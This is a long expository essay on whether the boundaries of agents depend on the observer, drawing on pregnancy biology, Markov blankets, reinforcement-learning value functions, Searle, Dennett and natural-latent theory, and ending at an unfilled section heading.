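# Whether the boundaries between agents depend on the observer, and how causal coupling bears on where one agent ends

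## What it means for an agent's boundary to depend on the observer

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of some goal. Definitions vary, and people argue over whether a thermostat or an ant colony qualifies, but most accounts give an agent a boundary that separates its inside from everything else. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-part definition that begins with the boundary. The other three parts are that the system is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does to meet them. All three presuppose that someone has settled what counts as the system.

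Philosophers, biologists, physicists and computer scientists disagree about whether an agent's boundary depends on the observer. Some hold that boundaries exist independently of observers, who discover them. Others hold that where an agent ends depends partly on the variables an observer tracks, the scale they work at and what they want to know. Agents also act on one another across their boundaries, which complicates both views.

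### One individual or two

Two people who know the same anatomy can disagree about whether a pregnant woman is one individual or two. Meincke (2021), in *One or two?*, traces the disagreement to two philosophical views of pregnancy. On the Containment View, the foetus is inside the mother as if in a container, and people who hold this view usually count two individuals. On the Parthood View, developed by Elselijn Kingma, the foetus is part of the mother, roughly as a kidney is, so the natural count is one.

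Kingma uses embryology to argue for the Parthood View, which holds that the foetus is part of the mother. The mother's body keeps the foetus's surroundings steady along with the rest of her insides, and adjusts her metabolism to accommodate it. The placenta and umbilical cord physically join the two, and her immune system tolerates the foetus instead of rejecting it. But if the parts of an organism are not themselves organisms, the Parthood View implies that a new organism begins only at birth, and it seems odd to deny that the newborn is the same thing that was in the womb the day before. Meincke proposes instead that organisms are processes, that a pregnancy is one process that is splitting, and that the number of organisms is somewhere between one and two.

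Even someone who is sure that mother and foetus are two individuals still has to choose where the foetus ends, and that choice affects when it starts to exist. Kingma estimates that it starts about 16 days after conception if it comprises only the future baby, but at 4 or 5 days if it also includes the placenta, the cord and everything else within the outer membrane.

The case raises two questions. Is there a fact about where one agent ends and another begins, whoever is asking? And does the interaction between them help to fix the answer? All that exchange between mother and foetus might seem to favour counting one. Yet Crespi (2024), in *Nausea, vomiting and conflict in pregnancy*, describes the same exchange as partly a contest. Mother and foetus share only half their genes, so natural selection favours a foetus that takes more from the mother than selection favours her giving. A contest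 needs two sides. (Whether a foetus really pursues a goal is debatable; in this literature such talk is mostly shorthand for what selection has favoured.)

### Graphs, bits and interventions

Much of the debate uses a few tools from statistics. A causal graph is a drawing with one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. If an arrow runs from X to Y, X is a parent of Y and Y is a child of X.

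Suppose Ann flips a fair coin and whispers the result to Ben, who mishears one time in ten. Ben whispers what he heard to Cara, who also mishears one time in ten. The graph is Ann → Ben → Cara. Ann's coin and Cara's belief agree 82% of the time, so knowing one helps predict the other. But someone who knows what Ben heard learns nothing more about Cara's belief by asking Ann, which means that Ann's coin and Cara's belief are conditionally independent given what Ben heard.

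Mutual information puts a number on this. It is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one fair coin flip. Some papers use natural logarithms and report nats, each about 1.44 bits. The mutual information between Ann and Cara is about 0.32 bits. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|B), is the mutual information calculated separately for each value of a third variable B and then averaged. For Ann and Cara given Ben, it is zero, which is equivalent to their being conditionally independent given Ben.

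Conditioning can also create dependence. Suppose a lamp lights only when two independently flipped fair coins match. The coins share no information on their own, but they share one bit given the lamp's state, because an observer who sees the lamp can infer either coin from the other. This effect will matter for how a Markov blanket works.

All of these quantities come from observation, whereas an intervention sets a variable from outside and tests what changes. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. *Fetal manipulation of maternal metabolism* (Lopez-Tello, Yong and colleagues, 2023) describes an intervention in pregnant mice. In the hormone-producing cells of the mouse placenta, only the father's copy of a growth gene called *Igf2* is active. The researchers deleted that copy in whole litters, and in control litters they deleted the mother's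 inactive copy. Pregnant mice normally become resistant to insulin, which leaves more glucose for the young, but the mothers of the altered litters did not develop this resistance. Late in pregnancy, their foetuses were 9% lighter than the controls and had 33% lower blood glucose, although the placentas weighed the same. A change confined to the placenta had altered the mother's metabolism, which correlations between hormone levels could not have established as clearly.

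Mother and foetus are coupled, meaning that the next state of each depends on the present state of the other. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) gives a general form of coupling, in which an agent's next state depends on its own present state and on "port" variables through which the environment affects it. The environment's next state depends on the agent in the same way. The ports are interface variables "at the chosen system boundary and scale", so someone has to choose the boundary and scale before applying the equations.

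### The Markov blanket worked through

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term Markov blanket in 1988, for use in statistical inference. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, apply it to objects and agents. Call the variables inside Z, the blanket B and everything else S. Then B is a Markov blanket for Z if

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) p(z | b)

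which is the same as I(S;Z|B) = 0. Some authors add that B must be the smallest set that does the job, and others reserve the name Markov boundary for that smallest set. In a directed graph there is a recipe for finding it: take the parents of the inside variables, their children, and the other parents of those children.

A heating system whose controller works from an outdoor thermometer can be modelled with six variables: the outdoor temperature (O), the thermometer reading (T), the controller's signal to heat or not (C), the heater (H), the power supply (P) and the household electricity meter (M). The causal arrows are O → T, T → C, C → H, P → H, H → M and P → M. The arrow P → M is included because other appliances also draw current.

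If only the controller is inside the boundary, its Markov blanket consists of its parent, the thermometer reading (T), its child, the heater (H), and the heater's other parent, the power supply (P). The weather (O) and the meter (M) are outside the blanket. Someone who knows T, H and P learns nothing more about the controller from O or M.

The recipe includes the children's other parents because knowing a child's state can make its parents dependent, as with the lamp and the two coins. This is why it includes the power supply, even though no arrow connects the supply to the controller. Suppose that at today's reading the controller is as likely to call for heat as not, that the power is on half the time, and that the heater runs only when it has both a call and power. If the heater is off, the chance that the controller is calling for heat is one in three. Learning that the power is on lowers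 that chance to zero, while learning that it is off raises it to a half. Averaged over the heater's two states, the supply and the controller share about 0.19 bits of information once the heater's state is known, and none before.

The same household gives different blankets under different choices:

| Put inside | Variables the observer has | Blanket | Left outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | all six | T, H, P | O, M |
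| T and C | all six | O, H, P | M |
| C and H | all six | T, P, M | O |
| C | all but P | T, H, M | O |

The recipe for finding a Markov blanket requires a choice of what counts as inside. It will find a blanket around the controller and its thermometer or around the controller and its heater, but it doesn't rank these groupings as agents. Beck and Ramstead write that a Markov blanket indicates a possible way of dividing a system into two interacting parts, "and nothing else". To choose among possible divisions, their algorithm also needs a preference for those that make the overall dynamics simple.

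People who apply blankets to agents usually divide them again into sensory variables, which act directly on the inside, and active variables, which act directly on the outside. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) uses the same division, with the names sensory data and actions. For the controller, the thermometer is sensory and the heater is active. The power supply fits neither role well, since it sends nothing to the controller and receives nothing from it. Where the division works, it gives the probability of each action given the sensory history, which researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) call a policy. Beck and Ramstead point out that the equations are symmetric. If the labels are swapped, the same blanket gives the "policy" of the environment towards the agent, so the statistics alone do not determine which side is the agent.

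An indoor thermometer would have made a loop, because the heater would warm the room that the thermometer measures. The recipe does not allow loops. For systems that feed back on themselves Beck and Ramstead write equations of change instead:

ds/dt = f_s(s, b) + noise
db/dt = f_b(s, b, z) + noise
dz/dt = f_z(b, z) + noise

The equation for the inside variables z doesn't include the outside variables s, the equation for s doesn't include z, and the noise terms are independent. Inside and outside can therefore influence each other only through the boundary variables b, so their histories are independent given the whole history of b.

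There is a separate dispute about whether a blanket of this kind is a real surface or a feature of someone's model. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) distinguishes the two readings even for a coffee cup.

### Four things "observer-relative" can mean

People who call a boundary observer-relative may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often has no bearing on the others.

The boundary may depend on the choice of variables and scale. Abel and colleagues rely heavily on this point. They cite Nan Jiang's work on learning programs, where one can draw the boundary around a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and even basic quantities such as the program's best policy change with that choice. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) concerns a simulated chemical mixture whose spots grow and divide a little like cells. With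 a thin boundary around a spot, defined by the flow or the concentration at its edge, inside and outside stayed dependent. With a thick band of the surrounding chemical field, the dependence fell below 0.01 nats. Whether a spot "has a blanket" therefore depended on which variables the tester chose. The thick band also worked for blank discs placed in the gaps between spots, which makes it a poor way to pick out organisms.

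The boundary may depend on the observer's purpose. A stand of quaking aspen can look like thousands of trees but share a single root system. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, asks whether we can count such cases however we like, and suggests that different contexts may call for different answers. Identical twins, for example, deserve two votes, though they may form a single unit in some other sense. A lichen, which is a fungus living with algae or photosynthetic bacteria, can count as one individual, two or three. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals*, the philosopher John Dupré holds that the world itself contains all of these overlapping individuals. On that view, an observer's purpose only selects among boundaries that already exist, so dependence on purpose does not by itself show that observers create the boundaries.

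The boundary may depend on what the observer can measure. In the last row of the table, an observer who cannot see the power supply has to include the electricity meter in the blanket, because the meter now provides information about the supply. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) covers the general problem, using different graphs to find the blanket depending on whether there are hidden variables, loops or both. In biology, a team sampling fungus in Michigan in the early 1990s found so much genetic identity across a large area that they argued it was a single individual, weighing more than ten tons and more than 1,500 years old. Other scientists disputed that it was one individual. If the team was right, though, the fungus was one individual before anybody sampled it, and only knowledge of its boundary depended on the instruments. The claim that the boundary depends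 on what can be measured is the weakest of the four, and a realist can easily accept it.

Finally, the boundary may depend on the agent's own model of itself, in which case the observer is the agent. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) ties the edge of a self to the range of things an agent tries to manage, so a colony's self would extend well beyond that of any one cell in it. A self-model can be wrong about the body, as when people with phantom limbs feel an arm that surgeons have removed. Unlike a boundary drawn by an outsider, a self-model can also change the agent's behavior, because an agent that treats something as part of itself may start to defend it.

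### Relative without being arbitrary

Most of this vocabulary echoes the philosopher John Searle's distinction, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), between intrinsic and observer-relative features of the world. The mass and chemical composition of an object on his desk are intrinsic. The object is also a screwdriver, but this is observer-relative because it depends on people having made it, using it or regarding it as one. As a rough test, Searle counts a feature as intrinsic if it could exist even if there had never been any sentient beings.

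Searle adds that observer-relative facts can still be objective, in the sense that anyone can check them. A stone is a paperweight only relative to the people who use it as one, but whether they do is not a matter of opinion. The beauty of the moon tonight is also relative to observers, and it is a matter of taste as well. So showing that boundaries are observer-relative does not yet show that they are up to us.

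Searle writes in passing that causal relations set the boundaries of systems, and his examples of systems range from mountains and molecules to babies. That makes a system's boundary intrinsic, or independent of observers, though he asserts this more than he argues for it. He treats functions differently. Hearts pump blood whatever anyone thinks, but calling pumping the heart's *function* brings in a value, such as survival, that observers hold. Searle's lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* similarly distinguishes patterns from interpretations. Explorers might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but nothing functions as a chair until somebody treats it as one. If having a goal is like having a function, a thermostat's physical boundary could be intrinsic even though its status as an agent is not. Conscious agents would be an exception, since Searle counts mental states as intrinsic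 to whoever has them. By the same reasoning, an agent's model of its own boundary is an intrinsic fact about that agent, even when the model is mistaken.

Physical structure limits what observers can assign to a thing but doesn't fully determine it. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy*, notes that a coin can turn a screw but still isn't a screwdriver, and argues that Searle has no good account of the difference. Agent boundaries seem similar. In the heating example, physics rules out most sets of variables as blankets for the controller, but it leaves open whether to look for a blanket around the controller alone or around the controller and its heater.

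Velocity is the standard example of something relative but not arbitrary. A passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30. Her velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform, and there is no further fact about her "real" velocity. An answer of 40 would still be wrong relative to either. Adding or subtracting 30 converts one correct answer into the other, and some quantities are the same in both, such as how fast she is gaining on the passenger ahead of her. Velocity depends on a frame of reference, but a frame need not be anybody's opinion. Velocity therefore also passes Searle's test for intrinsic features, because two asteroids would have a relative velocity in a universe without minds.

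Abel and colleagues borrow the word "frame" from physics to describe the choices someone must make before asking whether a system is an agent: a boundary, a set of causal variables, a standard for what counts as a meaningful goal, and a standard for what counts as adapting. They call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than calling them relative. Their examples show that many systems admit more than one plausible frame, but not that all frames are equally good, and the paper leaves open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. It also doesn't define a frame mathematically. Physics has a rule for converting a velocity measured on a train into one measured from the platform, but there is no such rule yet for converting between frames of agency, so the comparison with physics is incomplete.

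Boundaries also differ in whether they follow a discontinuity in the world. *The Mereotopology of Pregnancy* calls the edge of an organ a bona fide boundary, and the edge of "this organ minus one cell" a fiat boundary, one that exists only because someone drew it. Godfrey-Smith similarly worries about being too relaxed about boundaries. Living things on earth mostly come in distinct, countable units that persist while matter passes through them, and this needs explaining even if aspens and lichens are borderline cases.

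### Causal pressure

Causal pressure is a descriptive phrase for the influence that interacting agents exert on each other's states, including their efforts to cross or hold a boundary. It is not an established measure and has no unit. Researchers have several measures of influence between coupled systems, but none corresponds exactly to causal pressure.

Pregnancy shows why the pressure one agent puts on another is hard to measure. The placenta releases a hormone, GDF15, that causes nausea and, on Crespi's reading of the evidence, raises the mother's blood glucose. Her body appears to respond with more insulin, which lowers it. Crespi compares this to a tug of war, in which both sides may exert great effort while the rope hardly moves. Knocking out the hormone may have little or no visible effect, because it removes both the pressure and the response to it. A small effect is therefore poor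 evidence that the pressure was small. Opposing pressures do not always cancel, though, since the *Igf2* deletion did change the mothers.

Mutual information can also fail to detect causal coupling. If two people lean on opposite sides of a door with steady, equal force, nothing varies, so the mutual information between any parts of the system is zero bits, even though both people are pushing hard. The effect of their pushing becomes visible only when one of them steps back and the door moves.

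## Philosophical arguments for and against a boundary that needs no observer

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue that a genuine agent draws its own boundary. Abel and colleagues take most of their definition of agency from that paper but conclude that somebody always has to choose the boundary.

### The argument for frames

Barandiaran and colleagues set three conditions for being an agent. An agent must define its own individuality, meaning that it marks itself off from its surroundings. It must be an active source of its interactions with them. And it must regulate that activity by its own norms, so that it can succeed or fail. Abel and colleagues split the condition about norms into having goals and adapting to meet them, a minor change that makes four conditions. Much more importantly, they reword the condition about individuality to require only that an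 agent have a boundary, so the system no longer has to produce the boundary itself.

A frame contains one choice for each of the four conditions. The first choice is a boundary, such as a Markov blanket or a cut through a causal graph. According to the argument, nobody can check a condition without first making the corresponding choice.

The problem is easiest to see with goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if it wanted 20 degrees, and a rock rolling downhill behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom. Researchers who infer goals from behavior face a formal version of this problem. If every outcome is worth zero, all actions are equally good, so a goal that assigns zero to everything fits any behavior. Ruling out that goal takes an extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Similarly, a rule that pairs each input with a fixed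 output is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only changes in the rule count. For the source of action, Abel and colleagues cite a causal test for agents, and the test's result depends on the variables in the model.

On individuality, they claim that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries, and that important quantities can change depending on which one an observer picks. They support this with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr and a result from reinforcement learning.

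Abel and colleagues describe their arguments as purely philosophical. They do not formally prove that agency depends on the frame, though they suspect the field already has what it needs to do so.

### The person with the stick

In Bohr's example, a stick can count as part of the person using it or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. His essays describe someone feeling their way around a dark room with a stick. It feels like an object in the hand if they hold it loosely, but if they hold it firmly, it stops feeling like a foreign body and they feel the wall at its far tip.

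The stick example from Abel and colleagues shows that more than one boundary is plausible. But tightening the grip also changes the physical coupling between hand and stick. With a firm grip, a knock at the tip reaches the hand almost unchanged, while a loose grip loses much of it, and anyone could measure the difference. The boundary moves because of something the person holding the stick does, so the example is better evidence that the boundary depends on the activity than that it depends on the observer.

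The boundary still depends partly on the observer. A grip can be more or less firm, and there is no particular force at which a stick becomes part of the person holding it. An observer who wants a yes or no answer has to pick a threshold.

### Moving the line in reinforcement learning

The claim that quantities change with the boundary comes from *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019). In reinforcement learning, a program observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, and the goal is to maximize total reward over time. Much of the theory concerns Q*, a function that gives the expected total reward from taking a given action in a given state and acting as well as possible afterwards.

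Suppose a program learns to play a video game from the screen, and its engineers shrink each image before the program's neural network sees it. The states are the small images if the shrinking step counts as part of the environment, and the full-sized images if it counts as part of the agent. The program plays the same way under either description, but the optimal action-value function, Q*, is generally different because it is defined over different states.

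Jiang gives a minimal example with two equally likely situations, A and B, and one possible action, which earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner has only one hypothesis available, that the action is worth 0.5 everywhere. If the boundary is moved so that some earlier step in the environment erases the difference between A and B, there is only one situation, in which the action earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.5.

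A standard theorem guarantees that the learned policy earns at least

v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

where v* is the best achievable average reward, ε is the error from imperfect fitting, ε_approx is the average squared error of the best available hypothesis, and C measures how well the data cover the possible actions. Here v* is 0.5, C is 1 and ε is 0.

| | A and B distinct | A and B merged |
|---|---|---|
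| True value of the action | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| Squared error of the hypothesis | 0.25 | 0 |
| Guaranteed average reward | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Actual average reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The learner and its rewards are the same in both columns. But when A and B are distinct, the guarantee rules nothing out, because no reward in the example is below zero.

Jiang lists the quantities that depend on the line. They include Q*, the optimal policy, the reward an optimal policy earns, and the Bellman error, which measures how far a proposed value function is from being consistent from one step to the next. The expected reward of any fixed policy from the starting conditions does not depend on the line, because one can estimate it by running the policy and averaging. (Abel and colleagues credit this list to Jiang's Proposition 10, but that proposition makes a related point: no algorithm can reliably tell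 from a finite sample of ordinary data whether the available hypotheses include the true Q*.)

The optimal policy changes because moving the boundary changes what the agent can observe. Jiang's example amounts to a game that ends with a choice between two doors. Earlier moves can raise the chance that the prize is behind the left door. A player who can't see behind the doors should spend the game raising that chance and then pick left. If the boundary gives the player a view behind the doors, the player always wins, and the earlier moves don't matter. A player without that view would therefore learn nothing useful about the earlier moves by copying one who has it.

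It is debatable whether this is one agent with two optimal policies. The player who sees through doors has information that the other lacks, so it seems more natural to say there are two possible agents, each with its own optimal policy. The video game is a better example for Abel and colleagues, because the same physical program runs in both cases and only the description changes.

Jiang also argues that ordinary data cannot determine a quantity that varies with the boundary, because the data are the same wherever the boundary is drawn. He uses this to explain an earlier finding that nobody can learn the Bellman error of a single function even from unlimited data. An experimenter could learn more by repeatedly returning the system to the same state and watching what happens next. But this too can presuppose a boundary, because the experimenter must decide what the state includes. Restoring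 the computer's entire memory also restores its random number generator, so every run is identical, whereas the outcome can vary if the experimenter repeats only the earlier observations and actions.

Jiang then spends much of the paper trying to remove the dependence. He replaces the usual assumptions with ones that refer to states and actions only through the learner's available hypotheses, averaged over data that the system would naturally generate. In the example with A and B, the new analysis guarantees a reward of 0.5 wherever the line is. He doesn't propose giving up the older analyses, which are mathematically easier. The result shows that some familiar quantities depend on how the system is described, but that a researcher can often find others that don't. This partly supplies the missing rule for converting between frames, though only for one family of learning problems.

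### From several boundaries to an arbitrary choice

The claim about individuality is only that many boundaries are plausible. Abel and colleagues do not give enough argument to show that the choice among them is arbitrary.

Calling some boundaries plausible implies that others are not. Nobody proposes a boundary around the person's left hand, the stick and a lamp across the street. Whatever standard excludes that boundary might also rank the ones that remain. It might leave ties, but an observer choosing between two tied candidates has much less freedom than one who can draw the boundary anywhere.

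Choosing a subject also differs from choosing a frame. A person can reach about a metre, and a person with a stick can reach about two. That doesn't make reach relative to the observer, because these are two overlapping systems, each with a definite reach. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that individuality may seem different from the other conditions, since it selects the system under discussion, and that it is natural to say a different boundary gives a different agent. They reply that their case doesn't rest on individuality alone, because the other three conditions also depend on frames. This reply defends the claim that agency depends on the frame, but doesn't support the claim that boundaries do.

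Disagreement about some systems does not imply disagreement about all of them. According to the claims about action and adaptation, two plausible choices give opposite answers in some cases. Similarly, reasonable people disagree about how few hairs make a man bald, but a man with no hair is bald by every reasonable standard. If every reasonable frame made a hunting wolf an agent, its agency would depend on the frame only in a technical sense.

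Abel and colleagues mention choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. If that is a good principle, the choice isn't arbitrary. A relativist can answer that "predicts best" is incomplete until someone decides what to predict, how far ahead and with how much computing power. That answer seems right, and much of the dispute depends on how much those decisions matter in practice.

### Agents that draw their own boundary

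Barandiaran and colleagues accept that observers can divide up most things however they like. A table, a pen, some paper and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds the grouping useful. Gravity holds a planetary system together and linked parts hold a clock together, but they think what belongs to the clock *as a clock* still depends on someone's use for it. Similarly, they think people usually call a robot an agent because its parts move as a unit and its designer judges the whole by some standard of performance.

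One argument against leaving all boundaries to observers is that it leads to an infinite regress. If an agent needs an observer to separate it from its surroundings, and the observer is also an agent, then the observer needs another observer, and so on. To end the regress, some agent must have an identity that is, in the philosopher Hans Jonas's phrase, "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

The regress is a much bigger problem for the view that observers *create* every agent's boundary than for the view that boundaries are relative to variables or scale. A boundary, like a velocity, could be relative to something without any observer being present. The argument also allows a mixed view, on which a few agents have boundaries of their own and create the boundaries of everything else.

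Their positive account starts with a cell. The cell's chemical reactions build and repair its membrane. The membrane keeps the reactants together and controls what enters and leaves, and few of the reactions would continue without it. So the cell keeps producing the difference between itself and its surroundings, and would do so even if nobody observed it. It also has needs, because some conditions let this process continue and others end it.

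They test the three conditions on several cases. A gas in a container fails because the container sets its limits. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but the tremor doesn't follow any norm of theirs. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's needs are met, but the mother provides the warmth. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions.

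Coupling makes the second condition hard to state. Physical interaction runs both ways, and a skydiver and someone who has slipped off a roof obey the same equations on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for the asymmetry in who changes the terms of the interaction:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S)

The Markov blanket equations are symmetric between the two sides of the blanket, and the third equation is an attempt to break that symmetry. S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its surroundings, Q is the set of conditions under which they interact, and p is a subset of those conditions that the agent can alter during some period T. For example, a diver on a cliff is interacting with solid ground, and can change that condition with a few muscle movements, after which gravity pulls the diver down.

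Changing conditions only partly distinguishes an agent from its surroundings. A landslide can also remove the ground from under someone, and the authors accept that surroundings sometimes change conditions by accident. An agent differs in doing so systematically and repeatedly. Someone also has to decide which quantities are conditions and which are ordinary states, although the authors argue that some constraints cannot be rewritten as states.

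Self-production doesn't settle every boundary either. A spider makes its web, repairs it, and eats what the web catches. The standard that makes the membrane part of the cell seems to give us a reason to count the web as part of the spider. Excluding the web requires a view about how closely the parts must depend on one another. Still, this leaves the observer far less to decide than if any grouping were allowed.

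In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) makes the stronger claim that autonomous systems that stay far from thermodynamic equilibrium ground a distinct form of causation, with actions in place of events, norms in place of laws and goals in place of equilibria. This would distinguish agents without an observer. But it requires a cell's organization to have effects beyond those of its molecules, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether it does.

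### Patterns that are there to be found

The philosopher Daniel Dennett is often placed on the relativist side of this debate because of his "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behavior by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. He contrasts it with the physical stance, which predicts from physical properties, and the design stance, which predicts from how something is meant to work. On his view, an agent is roughly anything that the intentional stance predicts well, so whether something is an agent seems to depend on the predictor.

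Dennett argues that anyone who doesn't see that people have minds is missing something perfectly objective. He imagines Martians who can calculate the motion of every particle on Earth but have no idea that people have minds. An ordinary person who overhears one side of a phone call can predict that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle of wine. The Martians can predict this too, after an enormous calculation, but they cannot see why someone with so little information got it right.

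His essay *Real Patterns* (1991) uses compression to explain what they are missing. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it all, even if nobody ever finds that description. For example, listing 900 dots arranged in alternating black and white bars takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots are the wrong color, a short rule plus the positions of the nine errors takes roughly 100 bits. If 25% are wrong, even the best coding needs about 730 bits, so the pattern is still there but saves fewer bits. At 50% the bars have disappeared. The number of bits needed in each case does not depend on what anyone wants from the dots.

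If this applies to boundaries, some ways of dividing the world into agents and surroundings allow much shorter descriptions of what happens, no matter who describes it. For example, treating the husband in the car as one unit with plans allows a much shorter description than treating his left half and the passenger seat as a unit.

The length of a description depends partly on the language it is written in. Switching from one general-purpose language to another can add at most the length of a translation program, which is fixed and so matters less as the data grow. When there is little data and two descriptions are close in length, the choice of language can still determine which is shorter.

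The choice of data is a more serious problem. A description that compresses data about the movements of cars may not compress data about the chemistry of their drivers' livers. Dennett also accepts that two people can find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and that both can bet on them successfully. He thinks no deeper fact would make one of them right. So the view can make boundaries objective without making them unique, since it rules out bad boundaries for every observer but may leave several good ones.

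### Whether different observers end up with the same summaries

A related argument is that observers will tend to agree because the world limits which summaries are useful for prediction. The usual example is a gas. Collisions between molecules quickly amplify small errors, so knowing one molecule's position slightly more precisely soon stops helping to predict where it will be. Pressure, volume and temperature then carry nearly all the usable information, even for an observer who cares about that one molecule.

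*Natural Latents* (2025) gives a mathematical version. Alice and Bob have each learned a model of the same observable variables, X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probabilities, but each explains the observations with their own hidden variables, called latents. When can Alice be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could work out hers?

Both latents must satisfy mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are conditionally independent given the latent. Alice's must also satisfy redundancy, which in the simplest case means that she can work out its value from either X₁ or X₂ alone. A latent that meets both conditions is called natural. If Alice's latent is natural, the guarantee holds, and without further assumptions no weaker condition is enough.

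The simplest case has a short proof. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Alice's latent is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, and the two functions always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's.

Two copies of a newspaper, for example, have different creases and coffee stains but share a text, which Alice can read from either copy. Bob might explain the resemblance through printing plates or computer files, but any explanation that fully accounts for what the copies have in common must determine the text.

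This is a strong result, because Alice and Bob can want different things and think in different terms. It is less helpful for boundaries, because Alice and Bob must already agree on the observables and on how to divide them into X₁ and X₂. If the observables describe a person and a stick, deciding which measurements go into which group is close to deciding where the person ends. The theorem shows that agreement about the parts can produce agreement about what connects them, but the dispute about boundaries is over what the parts are.

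A comment on an earlier LessWrong post, also called *Natural Latents*, makes a similar objection to the idea that categories are clusters of similar things. The commenter argues that dogs cluster together if one compares genomes and fur, but knowing to compare those properties already takes some idea of what dogs are like. The choice of which objects to group has become a choice of which properties to compare. The commenter grants that getting the same clusters from many different relevant properties is interesting in itself.

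The gas example has the same weakness. An observer with much finer instruments and an interest in the next instant instead of the next minute would track individual molecules and find pressure a poor summary. Supporters can reply that capable observers extend their senses, as people did when they built thermal cameras to detect infrared light, and that a wide enough range of tasks gives almost any observer a reason to do so. That makes convergence likely among general-purpose investigators but doesn't guarantee it, and how much convergence to expect is an empirical question.

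*A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* rates the mathematics behind this "natural abstraction" idea poorly, and a reply to it concedes that extending the results to finite approximations was harder than expected. The 2025 theorems allow for approximation, which answers part of that complaint, but they don't supply the observables.

### Two accounts in between

Two recent papers try to keep both the observer's choices and facts about the system. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, requires an observer to declare certain choices in advance. They include which variables count as outside, which details to ignore, how far ahead to look, and the policy by which the system maintains itself. Given those choices, a system is an agent if it passes three tests:

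- There is some set of safe states that the system can always stay within, using only actions it can afford.
- The coarse labels that describe it stay stable while the details underneath change.
- Its choice of actions makes a difference outside. The measure is empowerment, the greatest mutual information possible between a sequence of actions and a later outside state.

Tsiokos tries these on a simulated system that moves around a ring, spends a budget and can repair internal damage. Over two time steps, every coarse label failed the stability test with repair switched off, and none failed with it switched on. In a separate comparison, however, a version without repair got a perfect stability score even though it had no safe set. Stable labels alone are therefore poor evidence that a system is maintaining itself.

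The choice of how far ahead to look can change how systems compare. In one version of the ring, the effect of a move depends on when the system makes it, so the order of moves matters. This version and a plainer one both had an empowerment of 1.05 bits over one step. Over two steps, this version had 1.66 bits and the plainer one had 1.12.

An answer can still be wrong after a frame has been declared. In another test, an outside schedule determines what happens next and the system's actions have no effect. An observer who mistakes the schedule for the system's own action measures one bit of control when the correct figure is zero, and so misplaces the boundary and sees an agent where there is none. But the observer can only recognize this mistake by knowing what the system can and cannot set, and Tsiokos says that the model assumes this interface instead of discovering it. He also accepts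 that "agency statements are always relative to a description". His account therefore shows how to check claims within a frame, but it does not settle which frame to choose any more than Abel and colleagues did.

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, argue that some systems summarize themselves with coarse variables, as an observer also does. In a cell, molecular interactions depend on some differences and not others, so the cell has an effective level of detail whatever a biologist measures. These internal variables then constrain the molecules. Horibe and Suzuki call this downward causation, though they don't mean that it breaks any physical law. They argue that an agent needs the whole loop, from molecules to internal variables and back.

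They distinguish two gaps. The internal gap is between what the system anticipates and what happens to it, and a working agent uses this gap to correct itself. The external gap is between the system's own dynamics and the observer's model of them. An agent's dynamics can reorganize in ways a fixed model doesn't capture. Their best example is the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which switches off genes for respiration when it gets warmer, because warmth usually means oxygen is about to run out. When experimenters reversed the relationship between warmth and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response.

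This gives a spectrum of agency. A rolling stone has no loop. A Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine, constrains its own parts but doesn't summarize anything. Large language models constrain their own parts and summarize, but Horibe and Suzuki exclude them because the models' designers chose the training objective. Bacteria have minimal agency, and humans have the most.

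The account makes an agent's level of description partly its own, which improves on leaving it to the observer. But its test for whether the constraints belong to the agent depends heavily on history. Two physically identical systems, one designed and one evolved, could get different verdicts despite having the same behavior and the same physical edges. The *E. coli* response changed through evolution over generations, so a lineage reorganized rather than any single bacterium. Treating the result as evidence about the cell therefore already assumes an answer to where the agent ends. Horibe and Suzuki also acknowledge that the measures they would use to detect the loop remain external evaluations. Even if a system might summarize itself without an observer, for now an observer still has to choose which variables to examine to detect this.

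## Whether a Markov blanket belongs to the world or to the model

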